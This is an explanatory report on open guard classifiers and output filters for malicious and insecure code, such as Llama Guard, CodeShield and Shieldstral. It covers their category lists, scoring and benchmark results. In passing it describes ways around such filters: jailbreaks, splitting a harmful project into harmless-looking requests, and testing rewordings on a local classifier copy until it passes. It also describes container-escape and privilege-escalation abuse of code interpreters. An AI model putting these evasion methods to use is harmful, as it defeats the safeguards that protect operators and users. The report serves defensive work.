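# Open guard classifiers and output filters for malicious and insecure code

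## Malicious code, insecure code and the places a filter can sit

A guard classifier is a language model trained to label requests to another language model, or that model's answers, as safe or unsafe, usually with the category of harm. Developers add guard classifiers to chatbots and coding assistants as input filters, which check a request before the model answers it, or as output filters, which check the answer before anyone uses it. Some output filters don't use a language model. Meta's CodeShield, for example, uses a fixed set of rules to scan generated code for known weaknesses. Developers can download CodeShield and Meta's family of guard classifiers, Llama Guard. Several other organisations have also released guard classifiers.

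### Malicious code and insecure code

Malicious code is code meant to do harm, such as ransomware or a program that steals passwords. Insecure code serves an honest purpose but contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Three cases mark out the ground:

- A user asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and the model writes one.
- A developer asks for a function that finds customers by email domain, and the model writes a database query that a visitor to the site can hijack.
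- A developer asks for a script that buys a cryptocurrency token, and the model writes one that contacts a fraudulent site.

*Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example of such a query: `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"`. The program inserts the visitor's input, `domain`, directly into the database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by database commands may be able to read or delete records the developer never meant to expose. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries.

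The cryptocurrency case is a real incident from November 2024, described in *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025). A user lost about $2,500 after running a trading script from ChatGPT. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam site. It counts as malicious code because the scammer meant it to do harm, even though nothing in the user's request hinted at that.

Tests of language models should keep these harms separate, but often do not. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts. They distinguish refusal evaluation, which measures whether a model declines to write malicious software, from vulnerability evaluation, which measures whether the code it writes for ordinary requests contains exploitable bugs. The two evaluations use different prompts and record different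 outcomes, and a model can score well on one and badly on the other. Young and Moody found that the literature on "code security" routinely conflates them.

A request for a working keylogger also differs from a request to explain how keyloggers work, because the code runs as written while the explanation leaves the reader with work to do. Young and Moody therefore argue in *Code as a Weapon* (2026) that coding models should be held to a higher standard of refusal than general chatbots. They had five language models sort 6,675 prompts from eight collections, of which 4,748 asked for executable software and 1,923 for knowledge. An earlier panel of five different models had given the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels read. Since every judge was a language model, this agreement is better evidence that the line is easy to draw consistently than that human experts would draw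 it in the same place. The distinction also seems to affect whether coding models refuse. In an unpublished benchmark that Young and Moody describe in their review, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the requests for knowledge but complied more often with matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model.

Code alone does not always show whether it is malicious. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, give the example of a script that encrypts a home directory, which a careful user might want for privacy and a ransomware gang might want for extortion. They therefore based their tests of attack assistance on the intent stated in the request.

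### Two catalogues and one technique

The US non-profit MITRE maintains a separate catalogue for each side of this distinction. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of software and hardware weaknesses that can become vulnerabilities. SQL injection, for example, is *CWE-89*, and ranked second, behind cross-site scripting, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, such as surveying a target network or hiding their presence on a machine they have broken into. Test designers use CWE to sort flaws in code and ATT&CK to sort requests for help with an attack.

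Static analysis examines source code without running it. A very simple rule might flag every call to `strcpy()`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space set aside for it. Many tools, including the open static analysis tool Semgrep, match patterns in the code's syntax. Rules like these find risky practices, which are not always exploitable because the surrounding program may already guarantee, for example, that the text fits. The rules also miss any weakness that nobody has written a rule for.

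### From the request to the running program

Suppose the developer who wants the customer search sends the request to a coding assistant with a filter on each side of the model.

The input filter receives the text of the request and, if the operator passes it along, the earlier conversation. "Safe" is the right label for this request, because no code exists yet and nothing in the text shows that the model will write an injectable query. The keylogger request gives the filter much more evidence, and the filter can stop the exchange before the model generates a word. That advantage shrinks when users hide their purpose. Bhatt and colleagues note that a model may comply when someone splits a harmful project into a series of harmless-looking requests, and an input filter that reads each request alone can miss the harm for the same reason.

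The model then answers, or refuses. If it answers, the output filter receives the result, and what it can detect depends on its type.

A guard classifier on the output usually reads the answer together with the request, which Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* calls moderating the response in the context of the prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats labelling requests and labelling answers as separate tasks, since users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is not a crime, and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. This kind of output check can catch a keylogger that the user obtained with an innocent-sounding request. It will probably pass the customer search, because guard classifiers learn to recognise harmful content and the query is legitimate code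 with a mistake in it.

CodeShield examines the code, with no reliable information about why anyone wanted it. Its rules target mistakes like the injectable query, so a competently written keylogger may match none of them. The scam script is hard for both types of filter to catch because a fraudulent web address looks much like any other. Catching it requires comparing the address with lists of known scam sites, which Chen and colleagues recommend doing after generation.

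Code that passes the output filter goes to either a developer or an agent, a program in which a language model takes actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. A developer can read the code before running it, though the ChatGPT user debugged the code several times without noticing where it sent the private key. An agent may run the code immediately. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) point out that agents now edit production code and act on web pages and emails that an attacker could have written. They argue that neither fine-tuning nor filters made for chatbots fully address these risks, and that agents need a real-time monitor as a last layer of defence.

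### Why refusal training is not enough

Most developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) calls this model-level safety and distinguishes it from system-level safety, which includes the filters around the model. Meta tells developers to expect that trained safeguards will work imperfectly and that some users will get around them, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety training. A separate filter adds a second obstacle, which is useful to the extent that the same jailbreak does not defeat both the training and the filter.

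Early tests showed that refusal training could leave large gaps. In 2023 Bhatt and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts based on ATT&CK to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, and the models complied with about half of them on average. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. The finding that specialised coding models complied more often than general ones is of more lasting interest. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that the coding models were better able to do what the prompts asked and might also have had less safety training.

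Refusal doesn't help with insecure code, because a request for a customer search feature gives the model nothing to refuse. In the same study, the models produced insecure code in 30% of test cases on average. This figure overstates what a developer would meet in everyday work, because Bhatt and colleagues built the cases from open-source code that already contained a weakness. The models that were better at coding again did worse, and the researchers guessed that a model that learns patterns well also learns the bad ones. Training a model specifically to write secure code reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OWASP's *PurpleLlama CodeShield*, a short entry from a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives this as the reason for a filter between the model and the codebase.

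Filters also let a developer set a policy for one product without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues found the moderation services of 2023, such as OpenAI's moderation API and Google's Perspective, poorly suited to this because they enforced a fixed policy. These services also did not distinguish the user's words from the assistant's. Llama Guard takes its list of hazard categories as part of its input, so a developer can edit the list.

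These filters block some legitimate use. Meta's guide gives the example of a policy against helping with scams, where a stricter filter is more likely to block questions about how a Ponzi scheme works or how to protect oneself from identity theft. Security professionals often run into this problem because much of their work resembles an attack. No single filter covers everything, and *Llama Protections*, Meta's overview of these tools, advises developers to combine them with other guardrails.

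### The two lines of work, and what "open" means

Both lines began on 7 December 2023, when Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced an umbrella project for safety tools. Its first release contained Llama Guard and CyberSecEval, a benchmark by Bhatt and colleagues. Meta's engineers wrote the Insecure Code Detector (ICD), a library of static analysis rules, to build and grade the benchmark's insecure-code tests. At that stage the ICD was a tool for evaluating models and did not yet protect any product.

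On 18 April 2024, alongside its Llama 3 models, Meta (2024) released a second version of Llama Guard and introduced CodeShield, which turned the ICD into a filter that runs while a model is in use. On 29 April 2025, Meta published LlamaFirewall, a framework for protecting agents, which it also uses in its own products. It combines CodeShield with the jailbreak detector PromptGuard 2 and an experimental check that scans an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent is following an outsider's instructions. Meta's *CodeShield* documentation now presents the filter as part of that framework.

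"Open" means different things for Llama Guard and the ICD. Developers can download Llama Guard's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and then run the classifier on their own machines or train it further. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, they must first accept Meta's Llama Community License. NVIDIA, which hosts the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, lists it as ready for commercial use, but under NVIDIA's own Community Model License, with the Llama 4 licence given as additional information. Meta published the ICD's rules under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with very few conditions, so anyone can read exactly which patterns it flags.

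This openness makes independent testing practical, because researchers do not need Meta's permission or a paid account to run thousands of prompts through a classifier. It also helps attackers, who can test rewordings of a request on their own copy of the classifier until the label changes to "safe", and only then send the request to a real system that uses the same classifier.

### How to read the test results

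Four numbers recur in tests of filters. Take 100 answers from a coding assistant, 20 of them harmful, and a filter that flags 24:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, 8 of 80, or 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73. The same definitions apply to insecure code, with "insecure" in place of "harmful".

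None of these measures is much use alone. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%. A test set of only harmful prompts can measure recall but cannot reveal false alarms. F1 leaves out the 72 harmless items that the filter correctly let through, so it does not directly show the share of ordinary users the filter obstructs. Many classifiers also produce a score, which for Llama Guard is the probability of the first word of its verdict, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system blocks. Lowering that threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce either.

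Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected to train and test Llama Guard, 48% were unsafe. In most products the share will be far smaller. If 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful, the filter in the table still catches 80 of them but flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 67% to about 7%.

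## How Llama Guard and other open guard classifiers define cyber harm

Llama Guard defines harm by a list of hazard categories, which the operator's software sends with every message to be checked. Other makers have written their own lists, and their coverage of computer crime varies widely. Meta puts hacking inside a broad category for non-violent crime, NVIDIA has a separate Malware category, and Google's ShieldGemma has no category for cyber harm. So when a classifier passes a request for ransomware, it may have misclassified the request, or its makers may never have trained it to detect such requests.

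### One call to Llama Guard

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a Python keylogger that starts when Windows boots and emails the log every hour. The assistant's operator has installed Llama Guard 4 as an input filter.

The operator's software first writes a prompt for the classifier, following the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The prompt opens with an instruction to look for unsafe content in the messages of one party, either the user or the "Agent", Meta's name for the assistant. The list of categories comes next, between tags, and runs from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse). The conversation follows, also between tags, and here contains only the keylogger request. The prompt ends with instructions to assess only the last message from the chosen party and to give the verdict in a set format.

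The classifier then generates its verdict as text. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas. The correct verdict on the keylogger request is "unsafe" followed by "S2", the code for Non-Violent Crimes. The operator's software reads the verdict and acts on it, perhaps by refusing the request or logging it for a person to review.

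Checking the assistant's answer takes another call, with a different prompt that names the Agent in its opening instruction and includes both the request and the answer. Meta tells developers to leave the answer out when they check only the request. In some of Meta's internal tests, described in the Llama Guard 4 card that NVIDIA hosts, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

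A bare verdict hides how close the decision was, which the score reveals. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* bases that score on the verdict's first token (a word or piece of a word):

unsafe score = P(first token of the verdict is "unsafe", given the prompt)

For a vaguer request, such as one for a program that records keystrokes "for testing", the classifier might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.35 and "safe" nearly all the rest. It will normally write "safe" because that word is more likely. An operator with a threshold of 0.3 would still block the request, while an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. The stricter operator would get no category code, though, because Llama Guard writes codes only after the word "unsafe". To obtain one, the software would have to supply "unsafe" itself and let the classifier continue.

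Some ready-made software discards the score. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3, for example, only searches the generated text for "unsafe" and collects the category codes, so a developer who relies on it cannot adjust the threshold.

### Dropping and rewriting categories

The simplest way to edit the list is to delete a category. Hugging Face (2025) provides a setting for this in its Llama Guard 4 software, `excluded_category_keys`, which takes the codes of the categories to leave out. For example, a company that runs an assistant for penetration testers, who attack their clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses, could exclude S2. The keylogger request would then no longer violate anything on the list.

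Deleting a category from the list only works if the classifier then ignores that harm, even though it learned about it in training. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard to do this. They randomly removed categories from the prompt during training, and when they had removed every category that an example violated, they changed the correct verdict to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model had to read the list and could not memorise which number meant which harm. Meta's card for Llama Guard 3 8B describes the training data but not this step, so operators of later versions should test whether deleting a category has the effect they want.

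Excluding S2 would also remove much more than the company intended. The same category covers fraud, money laundering, burglary and drug crime, and the company presumably has no wish to help with those. A better option is to rewrite the part of S2 that causes the trouble. Meta's template accepts a full description of each category in place of its name, and Meta invites developers to edit the descriptions. The company could replace the line on cyber crime with something like this:

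> Cyber crimes (ex: breaking into systems or spying on people without the owner's permission). Exploit code, scanners and keyloggers for authorised security tests are allowed.

This wording states the company's policy correctly, but the classifier cannot tell whether a client has agreed to the test, since anyone requesting a keylogger can claim that one has. The company would have to establish permission in some other way, for example by giving accounts only to testers it has vetted. The classifier could then catch requests that clearly fall outside the work, such as a request for help spying on a former partner.

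According to Meta's documentation, operators can also add categories, either by describing the new harm in words alone (zero-shot prompting) or by including a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). But Llama Guard learned its original categories from a large set of labelled conversations and has had no such training on the new one, so its accuracy on the original categories is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new one.

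### Cyber harm from Llama Guard 1 to Llama Guard 4

Meta has changed its definition of cyber harm twice. It first listed hacking by name under a category of crimes, then added a category for attacks on the machine that runs an assistant's code.

| Version | Release | Categories | Where cyber harm falls | S14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | December 2023 | 6 | Criminal Planning | No |
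| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | April 2024 | 11 | S2 Non-Violent Crimes | No |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | 14 | S2 and S14 | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 1B and 11B Vision | September 2024 | 13 | S2 | No |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | April 2025 | 14 | S2 and S14 | Yes, text only |

None of the six category names in the first Llama Guard mentioned computers. The closest was Criminal Planning, a general category for help with crime, which had to cover requests for malware. With Llama Guard 2, Meta switched to a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems. That taxonomy divides crimes by type and puts hacking in category S2, where it has remained in later versions.

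#### S2, Non-Violent Crimes

The model cards for Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 define S2 violations as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" non-violent crimes. They list six groups of these crimes: personal (including threats and labour trafficking), financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber. Hacking is the only example they give of a cyber crime.

Meta's prompt documentation has a slightly different definition, which gives "hacking, spyware, malware" as examples of cyber crime. This longer wording covers the keylogger because a keylogger is a form of spyware. Under the shorter wording, the classifier has to generalize from hacking to writing a surveillance program. The shortest version of the prompt lists only category names, so "Non-Violent Crimes" appears without any explanation and the classifier depends entirely on its training. Meta's cards do not report how much the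 choice of wording changes the verdicts.

All of these wordings rely on the idea of crime, which makes them hard to apply to security work. Scanning a company's network for open ports can be a crime or ordinary paid work, depending on whether the company agreed to it. The word "enable" is also broad enough to cover both an explanation and a working program, so S2 lacks Young and Moody's distinction between requests for executable software and requests for knowledge.

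The breadth of S2 limits what an operator can learn from the verdicts. The S2 codes in a log could come from requests for ransomware or for advice on fake invoices. An operator who wants to count malware requests has to read the messages or run another classifier.

#### S14, Code Interpreter Abuse

Llama Guard 3 introduced the S14 category. Meta designed the classifier to accompany Llama 3.1, which could call outside tools. One of those tools was a code interpreter, which lets an assistant run code it has written, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. The code usually runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the operator's server.

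Meta defines S14 violations as responses that seek to abuse code interpreters, and gives three examples:

- *Denial of service* makes a machine unusable, for instance with a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the server runs out of memory.
- *Container escape* uses a flaw in the container to reach the server outside it.
- *Privilege escalation* turns the limited rights of an ordinary program into the rights of an administrator.

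S14 therefore mainly protects the operator's own systems, while the cyber part of S2 covers crimes against anyone. A keylogger for someone's Windows laptop belongs under S2 even if an assistant with a code interpreter writes it. A script that tries to read other customers' files from inside the interpreter fits S14, although it may not exactly match any of the three examples.

Meta generated the S14 training data with two language models. One wrote safe and unsafe prompts, and the other wrote interpreter code that complied with them. The second model had no safety training, since a safety-trained model would have refused many of the unsafe prompts. For the safe examples, Meta focused on borderline cases to teach the classifier not to flag code that merely resembles an attack. This method produces many examples easily, but the attacks are limited to those a language model generated in 2024,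 and real attackers may use others.

On Meta's internal test of interpreter abuse, Llama Guard 3 8B reached an F1 of 0.885, compared with 0.683 for Llama Guard 2, which had no such category. The published scores for Llama Guard 4 average categories S1 to S13 and leave out S14, the interpreter abuse category, so its card doesn't show whether it does better or worse than Llama Guard 3 on this kind of abuse.

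Meta did not train every Llama Guard 3 model to detect S14. With Llama 3.2, Meta added two models to the family, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts images and a 1-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The card for the smaller model, *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, lists only 13 training categories. Mozilla.ai's documentation, however, describes a 14-category template for both the 1B and the 8B model, so a developer who picks the 1B model to save memory may wrongly conclude that Meta trained it to detect S14.

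#### Llama Guard 4 and the question of a successor

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). It is based on Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model in which each token passes through one shared component and some of sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the specialised components and trained what remained on new data and data from the earlier guard classifiers. About three quarters of this data was text only. Llama Guard 4 can judge an image and its accompanying text together, but S14 still applies only to text.

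Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. The menu beside Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation lists Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Glimmer, two models from 2026, but no later guard classifier. Prompt Guard 2 is not a replacement because it is designed to detect jailbreaks and instructions that an attacker has hidden in outside text, and a plainly worded request for a keylogger contains neither. It labels input "benign" or "malicious" and has no hazard categories.

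Meta has meanwhile kept releasing open models that write code. The card for Muse Glimmer on NVIDIA's site, from August 2026, advises deployers to add appropriate guardrails but does not name any. In October, Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and agentic work (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Developers who want a Meta guard classifier for these models still have to use one that Meta designed for Llama 4.

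### What other makers count as cyber harm

NVIDIA's classifiers have the most explicit default category for cyber harm. The 23 categories in *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) include S17, Malware, alongside Fraud/Deception, Illegal Activity and Criminal Planning/Confessions. Developers can therefore count malware requests separately or treat them differently from other crimes. But the model card lists only the category names, so developers cannot tell where NVIDIA would put a port scanner, an exploit for a known flaw or advice on breaking into a network. Advice on a break-in could plausibly fall under Illegal Activity or Criminal Planning.

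NVIDIA's output format also differs from Meta's. A single call labels both the user's message and the assistant's response, then gives one list of violated categories for the two. If a user asks for ransomware and the assistant refuses, the classifier should label the message unsafe and the response safe. If both are unsafe, the list does not show which categories apply to the message and which apply to the response.

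The Malware category carries over to later models. NVIDIA's newer multimodal classifier uses the same taxonomy, as does its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), which takes its default categories from the second version of the company's Aegis dataset of labelled conversations.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is closer to Llama Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists hacking, stealing and unauthorised drug production as examples of Non-violent Illegal Acts. The classifier can also label content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on the context or application. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This label seems well suited to security tools with both honest and criminal uses, although the report does not define it with such tools in mind.

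The Qwen Team created the controversial label partly by comparing strict and lenient classifiers. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. It then used each pair to label the half they had not been trained on, and marked an example as controversial when the two disagreed. The label therefore reflects disagreement between classifiers as well as any real disagreement among people.

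WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Ai2, detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, according to Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*. Cyberattacks are one subcategory of its training data, but it returns only yes or no for each of the three tasks. An operator therefore cannot use its output to exclude cyberattacks or count them.

ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian have no default category for cyber harm. ShieldGemma checks for sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, and Google's examples of dangerous content involve weapons, terrorism and suicide. Granite Guardian has a general category for harm and narrower ones for problems such as violence, profanity and unethical behaviour. A request for ransomware might still trigger the general category, but the category list does not guarantee it. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini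 Me* (k33g, 2026) describes two further uses of Granite Guardian, checking whether an answer is faithful to its source documents and finding errors in an agent's tool calls.

| Classifier | Closest default category | What it covers | What it judges | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | S2 Non-Violent Crimes, S14 Code Interpreter Abuse | Hacking; attacks through a code interpreter | Prompts and responses | Data from Llama Guard 3, plus new text and images |
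| ShieldGemma (Google) | None | Dangerous Content concerns physical harm | Prompts and responses | Synthetic and public data |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | None in its output | Cyberattacks appear as a subcategory of the training data | Prompts, responses and refusals | WildGuardTrain, about 87,000 examples |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | S17 Malware | Name only, without a definition | Prompts and responses | Labelled English conversations, translations and synthetic data |
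| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | Malware, or the operator's policy | The Aegis taxonomy by default | Prompts and responses | Real and synthetic text and images, with examples of reasoning about policies |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (IBM) | None | General harm and unethical behaviour | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Human-labelled and synthetic data |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Hacking, listed with theft and drug production | Prompts, responses and refusals | 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic examples |
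| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | None | Whatever the operator's policy covers | Any text the operator supplies | Further training of OpenAI's gpt-oss models |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | None | Whatever the operator's question covers | Prompts, responses and refusals | Public and synthetic data, including pairs of similar policies |

These differences complicate any ranking of the classifiers. Meta notes in the Llama Guard 3 8B card that a classifier should do better on a test set whose policy matches its own. The Qwen Team's results may show this effect. On the prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that includes cybercrime, ShieldGemma 9B scored an F1 of 0.61 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.99. HarmBench also covers other subjects missing from ShieldGemma's list, such as copyright, so the gap in cyber coverage can explain only part of the difference. Even so, the whole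 difference should not be attributed to classification errors by ShieldGemma.

### Classifiers that take a written policy

Some newer classifiers let the operator define harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, reads a policy the operator has written and reasons about the content before giving a verdict. Mistral followed in August 2026 with Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters and gives a one-word answer. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak places both among a growing set of open safety models that people can inspect and run themselves.

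Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the same content may be acceptable in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of categories can be right for both. This applies directly to cyber harm. Llama Guard lets an operator edit the list, but Meta trained it mainly on one set of categories. Mistral trained Shieldstral on many policies in varied wording, aiming to make it follow policies it had never seen.

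Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card divides each request into three fields. The instruction describes the setting and how strict to be. The query asks a single question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the content helps someone create malware. The document is the text or image under review. Shieldstral then compares how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as the next word:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

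If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67. Mistral's tests used a threshold of 0.5, which would flag this document. The division removes the probability of irrelevant words, whereas the score Meta describes for Llama Guard uses the probability of the first token directly.

A classifier that accepts any policy must distinguish between similar policies. To train for this, Mistral wrote sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless text into pairs of examples, each violating one policy but not the other. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, describes a pair that separates instructions for malware from discussion of cybersecurity. Both texts might mention ransomware and encryption, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

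Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, built a small application that shows how an operator might use this, with separate entry points and policies for public customer support and a security research lab. One of the lab's sample requests is for a plan to simulate credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords on many sites. In the lab's instruction field, the operator states that the users are authorised engineers in a controlled environment. This is a sensible place for the assurance because the operator writes the instruction, while the user writes the document. If the classifier accepted the same assurance from the document, any attacker could claim to work in the lab.

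NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B let operators supply their own policy, and Nemotron 3.5 combines that ability with the default taxonomy. The model card includes a sample policy that lists allowed and disallowed behaviour. The classifier would label a question about dietary supplements for cholesterol unsafe under the default categories, but the expected verdict is safe under the sample policy, which permits general health advice.

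Anyone who copies that sample policy loses the explicit Malware category. The policy includes an instruction to ignore any earlier policy, and its own list of disallowed behaviour covers violence, self-harm, drugs and weapons, among other things, but not malware or hacking. A keylogger request might still fail because the policy allows only safe and legal help. In *SingGuard 8b*, another open classifier, a custom policy likewise replaces the default risk categories, and the model checks content only against the replacement. Operators who write a policy for one unusual need therefore also need to restate the ordinary categories they want to keep.

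Mistral recommends a separate query for each policy, so checking ten policies takes ten calls per message. An operator can instead list the categories in the instruction and ask once whether the content is unsafe, but then a "yes" does not identify the category. Mistral also warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents. Both are common in code, since malware authors often encode parts of a program to hide them and ordinary projects can run to thousands of lines.

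### No default category covers insecure code

None of these default lists includes code that is insecure by accident. NVIDIA's Malware category is the closest in subject, but a database query with a mistake in it is not malware. S14 covers attempts to abuse an interpreter, which excludes an ordinary customer search. Granite Guardian checks tool calls for errors, but only for whether a call is well formed and consistent with the request and the available tools, so a call that passes can still run vulnerable code.

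Reading the word "enable" in S2 to cover insecure code stretches the definition too far to be useful. An injectable query does enable a later attacker to steal records, but only in the sense that recommending a weak bicycle lock enables theft. The examples in S2 all describe criminal acts, and nothing in Meta's account of its training data suggests that the company included ordinary code with accidental flaws.

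A custom policy could fill the gap, at least on paper. For the customer search from the previous section, an operator might give Shieldstral the following:

> Instruction: You review code that a coding assistant wrote for a public web application. Judge the code and ignore whether the request was honest. Treat text from users, files and other services as untrusted unless the code shown restricts it to safe values. Comments that call the code safe are not evidence.
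>
> Query: Does this code insert untrusted text directly into a database command?
>
> Document: the developer's request, followed by the assistant's code.

The right answer is "yes" for the query that joins `domain` to the command. It is "no" for a version that puts a placeholder in the command and sends `domain` to the database separately, because the database then treats whatever the visitor typed as data, never as part of the command.

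The policy has to name the weakness. A broader question, such as "Is this code insecure?", doesn't specify which flaws matter or how serious they must be. Almost any short example lacks something that a finished product would need, such as a limit on how often a visitor can search. An operator who also cares about hard-coded passwords (CWE-798) or commands that pass a user's text to the operating system (CWE-78) would need to ask about each weakness separately or list them all in the instruction.

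The policy must also cover cases where the classifier can't see all the relevant code. For example, another file may already restrict `domain` to a short list of approved values. The sample instruction has the classifier treat anything as untrusted unless the visible code restricts it, which favours recall but causes some false alarms. The policy needs a rule for deliberately vulnerable code too, since teachers and security testers ask for it.

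It is unknown whether any current classifier could apply such a policy reliably. Mistral's published tests of Shieldstral measure harmful content and refusals. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 on custom policies, but in areas such as finance, tax, prompt injection and book publishing. In those tests, letting the model reason before answering raised the score on a game-development policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score on a film-production policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

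An operator would therefore need a test set for each weakness, ideally made of pairs of functions that do the same job and differ only in the flaw. A classifier that flags both versions of the customer search probably flags database code in general. One that flags only the version that joins the visitor's text to the command may have learned the policy's rule. The operator could check this by renaming the variables and rearranging the code to see whether the verdicts stay the same.

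## How many requests for attack help the guard classifiers catch

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers. Llama Guard 4 flagged 58% of requests for help with cyberattacks and 63% of requests for malware, and it almost never flagged the harmless versions of the same requests. Four other classifiers caught more than 80% of both kinds of harmful request but raised more false alarms. In Meta's own 2024 test, the previous Llama Guard stopped about half of the harmful help that a model would otherwise have given. These figures all depend on who wrote the prompts and what they counted as harmful.

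### How Meta builds and scores its attack prompts

Bhatt and colleagues built the 1,000 attack prompts in CyberSecEval from three lists of sentence fragments, written by security engineers who specialise in attacks. The lists contain openings such as "As a security analyst", framings such as "write code that", and actions from ATT&CK, such as scanning a network for open services. The researchers joined the fragments in every combination, then had the model Llama-70b-chat rewrite the sentences to make them more varied and complex. The finished set has 100 prompts for each of ten ATT&CK categories, from reconnaissance to stealing data.

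The model under test answers each prompt three times. A pattern matcher first checks each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it finds none, Llama-70b-chat describes what the answer would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b uses the answer and that commentary to classify the answer as malicious or not. The score is the fraction of all answers classified as malicious.

To check this procedure, the researchers read 465 randomly chosen answers themselves. The judge's precision was 94% and its recall 84%, so it missed helpful answers more often than it raised false alarms. That makes the published compliance rates slightly too low, and the size of the error follows from the two figures:

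true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

For the 2023 models, the judge flagged about 52% of answers. If the hand-checked sample is typical, the true rate was closer to 58% (52 × 0.94 ÷ 0.84).

An answer counts as helpful if it is on topic and contributes significantly to the task, so a working script and a useful explanation both count. Nobody tested whether the answers could be combined into a complete attack. The judge came from the same model families as some of the models it judged, which can cause bias. Young and Moody cite earlier work showing that a panel of judges from different makers reduces this bias.

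The fragments also make the prompts harder to use for testing a guard classifier, because many of them supply an innocent reason, such as "As a researcher" or a request for a "benign example". A network administrator could have written the request to scan for open services. The 2023 models helped most with ambiguous requests like that one and refused most often when asked about hiding on a compromised machine or running code on it. A guard classifier that allows the port scan request has missed an item in the test, but many operators would want the request allowed.

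### Llama 3 with Llama Guard 3 in place

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (July 2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 models on the third version of the benchmark. The models complied with between 1% and 26% of clearly malicious prompts and requests to run malicious code. When Llama Guard 3 checked both the prompts and the answers, harmful compliance fell by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and by 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. These reductions are relative, so a model that would have helped with 20 requests in 100 without the guard would still have helped with about 10.

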